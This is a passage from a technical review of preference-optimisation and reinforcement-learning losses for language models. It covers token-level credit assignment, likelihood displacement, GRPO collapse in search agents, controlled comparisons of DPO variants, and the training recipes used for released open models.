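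π_ref · (π_DPO / π_ref)^(β₁/β₂) · exp(β₃R / β₂)

With β₁ = β₂ and no reward model, this is the DPO model. A larger β₁ moves the model further in the direction DPO moved it, and the reward model's score adjusts the result.

Starting from a supervised Llama-3-8B and using UltraFeedback, RTO reached a length-controlled win rate of 27.0% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 19.5% for PPO, 17.4% for DPO and 25.5% for SimPO. On Arena-Hard, corrected for style, it scored 20.3%, against 16.2% for PPO. It also matched PPO with an eighth of the data. However, RTO adds a second source of reward to PPO as well as giving rewards earlier, so these results don't show how much of its lead over ordinary PPO comes from assigning credit to tokens.

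Zhong and colleagues also prove that token rewards can make the best response much easier to find. For a vocabulary of A tokens and responses of length H, a learner that sees only whole-response rewards may have to try all A^H responses. With exact token rewards, it needs to try at most A^(ξ+1) if a strong model gives some response a probability of at least A^(−ξ). The learner can abandon a partial response as soon as its total reward so far is too low. With a vocabulary of two tokens, responses of length three and ξ = 1, it needs to try at most four responses instead of eight. DPO's token rewards are only estimates, so a learner relying on them could abandon a good partial response by mistake.

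### What fresh samples fix on their own

Sampling from the current model reduces squeezing and lets the reward correct bad responses that become more likely. It also makes the gradients of right and wrong answers conflict less. Since the probabilities of all responses add up to one, the average gradient of log π over the model's own responses is zero. If the model answers a prompt correctly with probability p, the average gradients of its correct and incorrect responses therefore satisfy

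p · ḡ⁺ + (1 − p) · ḡ⁻ = 0

These averages point in opposite directions, so lowering the probability of wrong answers raises the probability of right ones on average. Pairs collected elsewhere don't have this property, so their gradients can have a large positive inner product.

The balance holds for the average over all possible responses, but a real group may contain only eight. With two responses, one right and one wrong, the advantages are +1 and −1, so the two are weighted equally in opposite directions, as in DPO. With the gradients from the running example, the right response's log-probability would fall by 3. Fresh sampling also doesn't give 37 and 85 different credit in a wrong solution.

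### How penalising wrong answers holds back right ones

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, measured this effect one maths question at a time. They sampled eight answers to each question and kept only the questions with both right and wrong answers. For each of these, they made a single GRPO update, recorded the average change in the log-probability of the right answers, and reset the model.

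Right answers became less likely on a significant share of the questions with a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and many became only slightly more likely with two Qwen models. Deng and colleagues call both outcomes lazy likelihood displacement, which is broader than likelihood displacement because it includes small gains. When they set all the negative advantages to zero, many of the smallest gains became several times larger.

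However, removing the penalties altogether lowered the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on five maths tests from 41.1% to 39.8%. For some questions, the likelihood of the right answers even rose less than it did with the penalties, as expected if some penalties push probability towards those answers.

The questions with the smallest gains often had wrong answers that were nearly right, or that gave the right result in the wrong format. Deng and colleagues extend the hidden-embedding analysis of Razin and colleagues to groups of responses and use it to find the tokens responsible. Their method, NTHR (negative token hidden reward), scores each token j of a wrong response by comparing it with every token k of every right response in the group:

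sⱼ = Σₖ αₖⱼ · ⟨hₖ, hⱼ⟩

Here hₖ and hⱼ are the two hidden embeddings, and αₖⱼ reflects how similar the prediction errors are. A high score means penalising token j would hold down the likelihood of the correct answers.

NTHR sets a threshold by averaging the same score over the tokens of each right response and multiplying the lowest average by an adjustable factor. When a token in a wrong response scores above this threshold, NTHR multiplies its advantage by a number below 1. This reduces the penalty on tokens that are about as closely tied to the right responses as those responses' own tokens are. In one example, the question asked how many odd numbers are among the primes below 30. A wrong response left out 29 and counted eight instead of nine, but its high-scoring tokens included "odd", "prime" and "intersection", which belonged to correct steps.

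In the one-update test, removing the penalty from these tokens raised the likelihood of right answers more than removing it from the same number of random tokens. The evidence for better final answers is weaker. In the table, AIME 2024 and AMC are small tests, with 30 and 40 questions, while MATH500, Minerva and Olympiad are larger.

| Model | Average, GRPO | Average, NTHR | Change on small tests | Change on larger tests |
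|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 11.7 | 12.7 | +1.3 | +0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 | 28.5 | +3.0 | +0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 41.1 | 41.9 | +1.7 | +0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, harder data | 37.8 | 39.6 | +5.9 | −0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 33.9 | 36.3 | +7.9 | −1.2 |

NTHR had the higher average in every row, but the gain came almost entirely from the two small tests, AMC and AIME. For the 3B model, it amounted to five more correct answers on AMC and one more on AIME, with one answer per question. Averaged over all five rows, scores on the larger tests did not improve.

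### Collapse in search agents

Displacement can do more damage when a model acts in several steps. A search agent writes a query, reads the results, perhaps searches again, and then answers. Training such agents with GRPO often collapses, while PPO is more stable. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) trace the collapse to falling likelihoods of correct responses.

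In their main example, the likelihood barely changed at first, then fell slowly from about step 60 to step 120 while the reward was still rising. It then dropped sharply, the gradients grew, and training collapsed. They describe this as a death spiral, in which less likely responses produce larger harmful updates that make responses even less likely. When they repeated the one-update test at steps 120 to 140, correct responses lost probability on more than half of the questions.

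Many of the penalised actions were good. By step 140, about 60% of wrong trajectories began with a search that found the same documents as a correct trajectory. GRPO penalised these searches for later mistakes. The likelihood of the first action fell faster than that of the second, and the model eventually began to write nonsense.

The remedy, LLDS, is an anchor term that holds the model to its previous version instead of the original reference policy. It covers responses with an advantage of zero or more. If the total log-probability of one action in such a response has fallen since π_old, the loss adds

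λ · Σₜ max(0, log π_old(yₜ) − log π(yₜ))

divided by the number of tokens in the batch of protected responses. Only tokens that became less likely contribute. With λ = 0.01, collapse came at about step 220 instead of step 200. With λ = 0.2, training remained stable.

The next table gives the average percentage of exactly correct answers on seven question-answering tests. The PPO and GRPO figures come from earlier work, and GRPO's are from its best checkpoint before collapse.

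| Starting model | PPO | GRPO | GRPO with LLDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.3 | 31.2 | 36.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.5 | 33.6 | 44.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.1 | 35.0 | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 38.5 | 39.6 | 48.3 |

The base 3B model tended to search only once. Weakening the anchor on its final answer encouraged more searching and raised its score to 44.0%. These large gains strongly support protecting correct responses in this setting. They don't prove that displacement alone caused the collapse, because LLDS also slows policy changes in general. LLDS still penalises correct searches in wrong trajectories.

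### Tokens that react to praise or blame

One way to look for important tokens is to tell the model whether its solution was right and see which tokens become more or less likely. He, Wu and Wang (*Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit*, 2026) tested this on 400 solutions to maths problems. They rescored each solution twice, once after a prompt praising it as correct and flawless and once after one condemning it as wrong and incoherent.

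If the shifts in probability reflected correctness, the two prompts should have changed each token's probability in opposite directions. At least 82% of tokens hardly changed in probability under either prompt. Of those that changed noticeably under both, 91% to 96% changed in the same direction. The largest shifts were mostly on words such as "But", "So" and "Wait", while the probabilities of digits and mathematical operators barely changed.

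Training on the direction of these shifts made the model collapse. He, Wu and Wang gave the model the right answer to each problem, found the tokens whose likelihood shifted most, and replaced the sign of those tokens' GRPO advantage with the sign of the shift. This reversed the sign for only 1.5% to 5% of tokens, depending on the threshold. In every run, the reward fell from about 0.8 to zero within about 30 updates, and the model repeated words such as "the" and "but" until it reached the length limit.

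Their own method, Counterfactual Sensitivity Credit Reallocation (CSCR), keeps GRPO's signs and slightly reduces the weight of sensitive tokens. If s is the larger of a token's two shifts, ignoring sign, its weight is 1 for s below 0.05, and otherwise

w = 1 − γ(1 − exp(−10(s − 0.05)))

CSCR then rescales the weights to average 1 within each response. With γ = 0.2, a token with s = 0.2 gets a weight of about 0.84 before rescaling, and no weight falls below 0.8.

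| Model | Before training | GRPO | CSCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 47.7 | 49.0 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 69.6 | 71.2 | 73.3 |

These are averages over five competition maths tests, with 32 answers per problem. The size of the gain is surprising, because only about one token in six was sensitive in the initial analysis, so rescaling would raise the other tokens' weights by less than 4%. Giving sensitive tokens slightly more weight also beat GRPO, though by less, so some of the gain may not depend on which tokens CSCR weakens. Stronger reductions, with γ = 0.5 or 1, made training collapse. Words such as "But" may be a poor guide to whether a solution is correct, but the model still has to produce them to write coherent solutions.

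*Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (Li, Kallidromitis et al., 2026) reports gains from nearly the opposite rule. Its method, GCPO, gives more weight to tokens whose predictions change when the prompt asks for a wrong answer. Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 55.1% on five tests after training with GCPO on questions about images, compared with 52.7% for DAPO, a variant of GRPO.

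The request for a wrong answer explains little of this. On one of the tests, GCPO scored 83.1% with that request and 82.3% with the neutral "Answer the question", against 82.1% for DAPO. How GCPO turned the changes into weights mattered much more. It ranks the tokens within a response and spaces their weights evenly from 0 to 1. Min-max scaling the raw changes instead, which lets a few extreme tokens dominate, lowered the score to 62.5%. The two papers used different models, tasks and sensitivity measures, so they don't settle whether sensitive tokens should count for more or less. In both papers, moderate weights worked much better than extreme ones.

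### Actions inside long trajectories

Agents often write long passages of reasoning before a short action, such as a move in a game. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that, before training, action tokens made up less than 16% of tokens in every setting examined, and only 2.6% in one. If all tokens are weighted equally, most of the update therefore comes from reasoning tokens.

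To find informative tokens, they used the energy of the next-token prediction in a frozen reference model:

Eₜ = −log Σ_v exp(logit of v)

where the sum covers the vocabulary. They interpret high energy as uncertainty. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, the average energy of the action tokens had a correlation of 0.54 with how much the reward varied between attempts at the same puzzle. The average energy of the reasoning tokens had almost none. This links action energy to puzzles with uncertain outcomes, but it doesn't show that particular tokens caused success or failure. Energy isn't a pure measure of uncertainty either, since adding a constant to every logit changes the energy but not the probabilities.

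The ActFocus method gives reasoning tokens a fixed weight c₁ below 1 and action tokens the weight 1 + c₂ · σ(z), where z is the token's energy relative to other action tokens in the batch. It then divides the loss by the total weight. If 4% of tokens are action tokens, setting c₁ = 0.1 and c₂ = 0 raises the action tokens' share of the total weight from 4% to 29%.

With PPO, ActFocus improved the final success rate in all four environments, at two model sizes each. The largest gain was on small Sudoku puzzles, where a 0.5-billion-parameter model went from 16.2% to 81.4%. With GRPO, the average gain was 34.6 percentage points. GRPO often reached a good policy and then lost it, so part of that gain reflects greater stability at the end of training.

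In tests on WebShop, a simulated online shop, an agent trained using PPO with equal token weights bought an item that matched the instructions in 22.7% of episodes. Reducing the weight of reasoning tokens raised this success rate to 29.7%, and adding the energy term with c₂ = 1 raised it to 39.8%. At c₂ = 2 it fell to 25.4%. Removing reasoning tokens from the update eventually made training collapse.

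ActFocus increases the weight of actions in both successful and failed trajectories. In a search agent trained with GRPO, it would therefore strengthen the penalty on a correct first search when the trajectory fails. Combining ActFocus with an anchor such as LLDS might reduce this effect.

### When token signals degenerate

Some token signals put nearly all the weight on a few tokens. *ARCA* (Lafuente-Mercado, 2026) studies this problem in models trained with LoRA, a common kind of adapter that limits how far the model's predictions can move from the original model's. According to the paper, signals based on those predictions mostly reflect the original model's uncertainty or tiny differences that rescaling exaggerates. The weights can then become almost equal or extremely concentrated.

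ARCA (Adapter-Residual Credit Assignment) measures the adapter's effect directly, weighting each token by the distance between the model's last hidden states with the adapter on and off. It then rescales the weights to add up to one. To measure how concentrated the weights are, Lafuente-Mercado uses the effective-token ratio, 1/(T · Σ wₜ²), where T is the number of tokens. Equal weights give a ratio of 1, and weights spread evenly over 5% of the tokens give 0.05.

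The experiment trained Qwen3-1.7B on maths problems with GRPO for 100 updates, using the same adapter size for every method in the table. The last two columns give the percentage of 200 test problems solved by the model's most likely answer and by at least one of four sampled answers.

| Weights based on | Effective-token ratio | One answer | Any of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (equal weights) | 1.000 | 62.0 | 67.5 |
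| Improbability of the token | 0.052 | 52.0 | 65.0 |
| Fall in entropy after the token | 0.073 | 60.0 | 70.0 |
| Change from the original model | 0.055 | 56.5 | 67.0 |
| ARCA | 0.334 | 59.0 | 68.0 |

ARCA avoided extreme concentration, but equal weights solved the most problems with a single answer. The three-point gap between them is only six problems, and each method was run once, so these results can't rank them reliably. The effective-token ratio is still a useful warning sign that is easy to record during training.

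The experiment also doesn't show that LoRA caused the concentration. Language models predict many tokens with near certainty, so weights based on improbability would probably be uneven without LoRA too. Repeating the comparison while training all the model's parameters would test this.

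## Whether the gains hold up in controlled comparisons and in practice

Papers on these losses usually test a new method on their authors' own choice of model, data and settings. Three studies instead train models with several methods under a common protocol. The studies cover length normalisation, anchor terms and some pair weights, but no token weights.

### SimPO and length normalisation

DPO adds up log-ratios over a whole response, so length affects the margin. If training lowers the log-probability of every rejected token by 0.05, a 300-token response adds 15 to the margin and a 100-token response adds only 5. Length-normalised DPO uses the average per token:

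L = −log σ(β[ρ⁺/|y⁺| − ρ⁻/|y⁻|])

SimPO also averages over tokens, but it drops the reference policy and adds a target margin γ:

L = −log σ(β[log π(y⁺ | x)/|y⁺| − log π(y⁻ | x)/|y⁻|] − γ)

In *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) point out that length-normalised DPO is SimPO with a separate margin for each pair. That margin is larger when the reference policy already favours the chosen response.

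Suppose the reference policy gives the chosen response an average log-probability of −1.2 per token and the rejected one −0.9. With β = 2 and γ = 1, SimPO's σ factor starts at 0.83. If the two values were swapped, it would start at 0.60. Length-normalised DPO starts both pairs at 0.50. SimPO therefore pushes harder on labels that contradict the reference policy, which helps if those labels are right and hurts if they are wrong.

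Averaging over tokens also changes the effective β. If both responses have 250 tokens, length-normalised DPO with β = 5 is the same as ordinary DPO with β = 0.02. Comparing it with DPO at β = 0.1 therefore changes how far the model can drift from the reference model, as well as the treatment of length. When Huang and colleagues added length normalisation to AttentionPO, it effectively lowered β, and scores on MT-Bench and Arena-Hard fell.

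Ahrabian and colleagues trained Phi-3 Medium on safety preferences and scored its answers to prompts from another dataset with a reward model. They tried five values of β for DPO, six for length-normalised DPO, and 24 combinations of β and γ for SimPO, each with several learning rates and training lengths.

The best runs of DPO, length-normalised DPO and SimPO were nearly level. SimPO's best run beat DPO's on 51.1% of prompts and lost on 47.5%. Its answers were 23% shorter than DPO's, and length-normalised DPO's were 16% shorter. The gap in win rate was wider between each method's 75th-percentile runs, where DPO won only 44.3% of comparisons with SimPO. The main advantage of the newer losses was that good settings were easier to find.

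SimPO's larger grid may also have slightly inflated its best score. If scores differed between settings only through random noise, the best of 24 would average about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.2 for the best of five.

Later results on length normalisation are mixed. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) removed it from SimPO, which still had a length-controlled win rate of 30.5% on AlpacaEval 2 with Mistral-7B-Instruct, compared with 20.3% for DPO, so SimPO's advantage there must have come from something else. In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, length-normalised DPO without regularisation scored between 0.4 and 1.6 points below DPO with three models on the original AlpacaEval. With the paper's regularisation term, it scored about 0.4 points below DPO with two of the models, but 1.6 points above it with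 a supervised OLMo-7B. The original AlpacaEval does not correct for length, so length-normalised DPO may have lost some comparisons because of shorter answers.

### Eight losses, each with its own tuning

Gorbatovski and colleagues ran a much broader comparison, which took about 651 GPU-days. They tested each of eight losses with at least six values of β and, in most cases, several learning rates. They trained the chat models first with supervised learning on one dataset and then on preferences from UltraFeedback. They trained the maths models on pairs of worked solutions.

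Four of the losses are pairwise and depend on the difference between the two responses' scores. The other four are pointwise, with separate terms that push the chosen score up and the rejected score down. One of these, ASFT (Aligned Supervised Fine-Tuning), uses the odds of each response. The table gives Arena-Hard win rates for Llama-3.1-8B and average percentages over six maths tests for two Qwen2.5 models.

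| Loss | Type | Arena-Hard | Maths, 7B | Maths, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | – | 2.6 | 22.2 | 24.0 |
| DPO | pairwise | 19.0 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| IPO | pairwise | 19.1 | 30.0 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | pairwise | 21.5 | 28.9 | 31.5 |
| ORPO | pairwise | 20.9 | 29.7 | 32.8 |
| APO-Zero | pointwise | 17.3 | 28.4 | 30.8 |
| NCA | pointwise | 15.1 | 28.6 | 30.8 |
| Cal-DPO | pointwise | 15.2 | 29.4 | 31.0 |
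| ASFT | pointwise | 13.5 | 29.0 | 30.8 |

Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that after tuning, every method performs about as well as DPO or worse. The maths results fit this conclusion, since DPO had the highest average at both sizes. On Arena-Hard, SimPO and ORPO scored about two points higher than DPO, but each score is uncertain by nearly two points in either direction.

The split between pairwise and pointwise losses is clearer. On Arena-Hard and on maths at 14B, all four pairwise losses beat all four pointwise ones. If the type of loss made no difference, such a complete split in favour of the pairwise losses would happen by chance one time in 70. With smaller models the two groups overlapped, and on the easier task of summarising Reddit posts, seven of the eight losses had win rates between 90% and 93%.

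Their explanation is that a pointwise loss can fall when training shifts all the scores for a prompt without changing their ranking. The model may use capacity for these shifts that it could have used to learn harder rankings. Adding the same amount to both scores does not change a pairwise loss, which is also why DPO permits likelihood displacement. Controlling absolute likelihood may therefore reduce performance, but it doesn't always, since APO-Zero and NCA did better than DPO in speech synthesis.

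Another of their experiments shows that an anchor can be too strong. Starting from a supervised Llama-3.1-8B, ORPO scored 15.3% on Arena-Hard without its supervised term and 7.7% with the term at full strength. The anchors that helped in other work were usually much weaker relative to the preference loss.

The best β differed greatly between tasks. For DPO, it was 0.003 for Llama-3.1-8B on chat and 0.1 for Qwen2.5-7B on maths, so a chat experiment that uses the common default of 0.1 may give DPO a β more than 30 times too large. SimPO's best values in the same two settings were 1 and 20, which are 333 and 200 times DPO's, about as expected from averaging over a few hundred tokens. On short Reddit summaries, SimPO's best β was only ten times DPO's. Giving DPO and SimPO the same β is therefore unfair to at least one of them.

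### Twenty variants with fixed settings

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared DPO with 19 of its variants, using the same β for all of them. Li trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with each method, using five random seeds, and tested the resulting models on GSM8K. The preference pairs came from the model's own attempts at GSM8K training problems. To allow for 19 comparisons with DPO, Li lowered the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0026. No variant was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse. The table shows some of the results.

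| Variant | Average accuracy | Standard deviation | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9 | 0.6 | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.6 | 1.8 | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.4 | 0.8 | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| Cal-DPO | 52.2 | 1.6 | +2.4 | 0.093 |
| Conservative DPO | 50.7 | 1.9 | +1.0 | 0.492 |
| DPO | 49.8 | 2.3 | – | – |
| SimPO | 38.2 | 2.1 | −11.5 | below 0.0001 |

Li concludes that changing the loss shifts scores by only about one point, but the test is too weak to show this. A variant whose scores varied as much as DPO's would have needed a lead of about six points to pass. Li reports an 80% chance of detecting one-point effects, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that ORPO's 4.1-point lead failed the test. The result is evidence against very large gains, but not against the gains of one to four points that papers on weighting typically report.

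Another fault was that the code that orders the training data ignored the random seeds, so repeated runs of most offline methods produced identical models. Li fixed this and retrained five of the main methods with three seeds each. DPO's standard deviation in those runs was only 0.6, and at that level ORPO's lead would easily have been significant.

It is unclear whether the 20-variant comparison used the fix. Twelve variants ended with exactly the same loss for every seed, yet the results list a spread in accuracy for all 20. Identical models should give identical answers, because the test always picks the most likely token. The p-values depend on this unexplained spread.

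SimPO's poor result probably reflects its settings more than the method itself. With β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, the chosen response's average log-probability per token has to exceed the rejected one's by 5 for the pair to reach the margin. A typical token in the chosen response must therefore be about 148 times as probable as one in the rejected response. At β = 2, a difference of 0.25 would be enough. Li describes the settings as published defaults, but Ahrabian and colleagues took a β range of 1.0 to 2.5 from earlier work.

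When Li trained a 7-billion-parameter model, SimPO scored highest, at 85.8% against 83.9% for DPO and 76.4% for supervised training. Li attributes the reversal to model size, but it also depends on the scoring rule, because these scores count an answer only if it has the required format. Under a looser rule, DPO scored 85.0% and SimPO 81.0%, which put SimPO fourth of five. The seed fault also affected these runs, so each score amounts to a single run.

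The training data are also narrow. After training on grade-school maths, five methods scored within 0.5 points of each other on harder maths problems, and six did so on general reasoning tests. The preference pairs had little effect on those skills under any loss, so these results don't show how the losses would compare on varied preference data.

One pattern in the results supports anchors for problems with checkable answers. The two highest-scoring variants, ORPO and DPOP, both directly protect or raise the likelihood of the chosen response. Supervised training on correct solutions also beat DPO in the repaired runs, 54.4% to 49.1%. This fits the gains that Pang and colleagues got on the same test from a likelihood term.

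A smaller comparison in *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) also found little benefit in changing the loss. Four alternatives, including IPO, KTO and ORPO, did not consistently beat DPO at writing Amazon reviews.

### What a fair test of a weighting method needs

A fair comparison requires tuning β and the learning rate as thoroughly for the baseline as for the new method. Ahrabian and colleagues say it is common instead to compare the new method's best run from a search with a baseline at fixed settings. Copying a baseline score from an earlier paper has the same problem, because the score depends on that paper's tuning. GAW-PO's sweep over β was more informative because it also covered DPO.

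Testing a token-weighting method also requires a control that gives every token the method's average weight. AttentionPO and Se-DPO scale their weights to average 1 within each response, so ordinary DPO serves as the control. Ordinary DPO does not serve as this control for TIS-DPO, TGDPO and PORT, because their weights can change the overall scale. The GAW-PO and OTPO papers include suitable equal-weight controls.

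Shuffling a method's own weights within each response is an even stricter control, because it preserves their unevenness as well as their average. The experiments on TIS-DPO, GAW-PO and AttentionPO all lacked this control. For methods that filter pairs, the equivalent is to train on a random subset of the same size for the same number of steps.

Comparisons should account for length in the loss as well as in the answers. A length-controlled win rate corrects for a judge's preference for long answers, but it can't show whether the method chose the right tokens. OTPO got most of its gain by giving the two responses equal total weight. Comparing against a length-normalised version of DPO, with its own tuned β, would help separate that effect from token credit.

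The number of training runs a test needs depends on how much scores vary between runs. With the standard deviation of 2.3 points that Li reports for DPO, reliably detecting a two-point gain would take about 20 runs per method, even for a single comparison. With a standard deviation of 0.5 points, two or three runs per method would be enough. The seeds must change the training itself, not just the sampled answers, and researchers should check that they do.

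*Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) replaces yes-or-no labels with continuous scores. The method beat ordinary DPO by 3.9 to 4.6 points on the main reasoning tests, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.5 points across three seeds that changed the data order and the choice of pairs. The analysis corrects for multiple comparisons.

A fair test should include both answers scored by a judge and answers that can be checked for correctness, because the two can give conflicting results, as they did for WPO. Judged tests can also conflict with each other, as they did for Se-DPO, and their scores can change with the judge. *LSC-DPO* (2026) used currently available judging set-ups to rescore the Llama-3-8B models released with the SimPO paper on Arena-Hard. Every preference-trained model scored below the supervised model, and the methods ranked very differently than in earlier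 reports.

Papers on weighting usually report a length-controlled win rate. They seem to omit shuffled-weight controls and repeated training runs most often, followed by a properly tuned baseline. They include tests with checkable answers more often, but some, such as the TGDPO paper, rely mostly on judges for their main results.

### What released models use

Developers of open models have mostly chosen simple changes to DPO. For Llama 3, Meta used β = 0.1 and made three changes that correspond to an anchor, token weights and pair weights. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it did the following:

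- added a supervised term on the chosen response, with a coefficient of 0.2
- removed special formatting tokens, such as the marker that ends a response, from the DPO loss
- kept only pairs in which annotators rated the chosen response "better" or "significantly better", and dropped those with a slight or marginal preference

The formatting tokens appear in both responses, so DPO tries to raise and lower their likelihood at the same time. Meta found that including them in the loss could lead to repeated text at the end of an answer or to sudden endings. Setting their weight to zero doesn't require a judge or an estimate of each token's credit. Meta says the supervised term stabilised training and kept the chosen responses likely, but it doesn't report scores with and without the zero weighting or the supervised term.

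Results from other models suggest that the supervised term's effect varies. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* added such a term to DPO and measured win rates on the original AlpacaEval. The win rate rose from 91.7% to 93.5% with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but fell from 94.7% to 92.2% with Mistral-7B-Instruct and from 79.6% to 66.5% with a supervised OLMo-7B.

Meta also dropped a margin term that it had used in Llama 2's reward model, because it helped less as the data grew. Margins in a preference loss might lose value in the same way, though Meta did not test this.

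*Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced a family of open models built on Llama 3.1, chose its loss by comparing DPO, SimPO and length-normalised DPO. Only length-normalised DPO improved on the starting model overall. Djuhera and colleagues followed Tulu 3's recommendation when they trained six other open models, and *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses length-normalised DPO with β = 5 as the standard setting for OLMo 2.

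For Olmo 3, the ablations focus on the data and the order of training stages. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that further supervised training on reasoning written by Qwen3-32B made the model worse. Pairing the same kind of text with much weaker reasoning from a 0.6-billion-parameter model made it useful again, as the chosen side of DPO pairs. In single runs of the 7-billion-parameter model, the average score on ten tests was:

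| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Supervised | 70.1 |
| Supervised, then DPO | 72.7 |
| Supervised, then reinforcement learning | 71.9 |
| Supervised, then DPO, then reinforcement learning | 74.1 |

This supports having a preference stage and learning from rejected responses, but it doesn't compare one preference loss with another. The reinforcement learning stage builds on GRPO and weights every token in a batch equally in the average to avoid length bias.

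Pairs of this kind do not always work so well. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on data from five combinations of a strong and a weak model. The average gain was 0.55 points, compared with 3.18 for a more varied preference dataset made for OLMo 2. The combination of Qwen3 models used for Olmo 3 gave only 0.17 points, although Olmo 3 was a larger model trained on long reasoning. The choice of data made a bigger difference in this experiment than the choice of loss made in most of the controlled comparisons.

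Problems in a preference stage can also come from outside the loss. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, called experts. DPO on Olmo 3's reasoning pairs made the model less accurate than it was after supervised training, a drop that might be mistaken for likelihood displacement from the scores alone. The same recipe caused no such drop in a model without separate experts. After the developers switched off the mechanisms that spread tokens evenly between the experts, DPO improved the answers without harming reasoning.

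Length normalisation is still not universal. *Limite 1B* (2026) uses it, with β = 5, so that differences in length don't count as differences in quality. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), a smaller experiment, trained on 647 pairs, 447 of them about style. It normalised by length because the model could otherwise have satisfied the style pairs through length alone, and it also added a supervised term.

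*LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), by contrast, sums the log-probabilities and uses β = 0.5. For two 500-token responses, Limite 1B's setting is equivalent to ordinary DPO with β = 0.01, which holds the model to its reference policy 50 times less strongly than LLM-jp-4's setting. That difference could easily outweigh the effect of moderate token weights.
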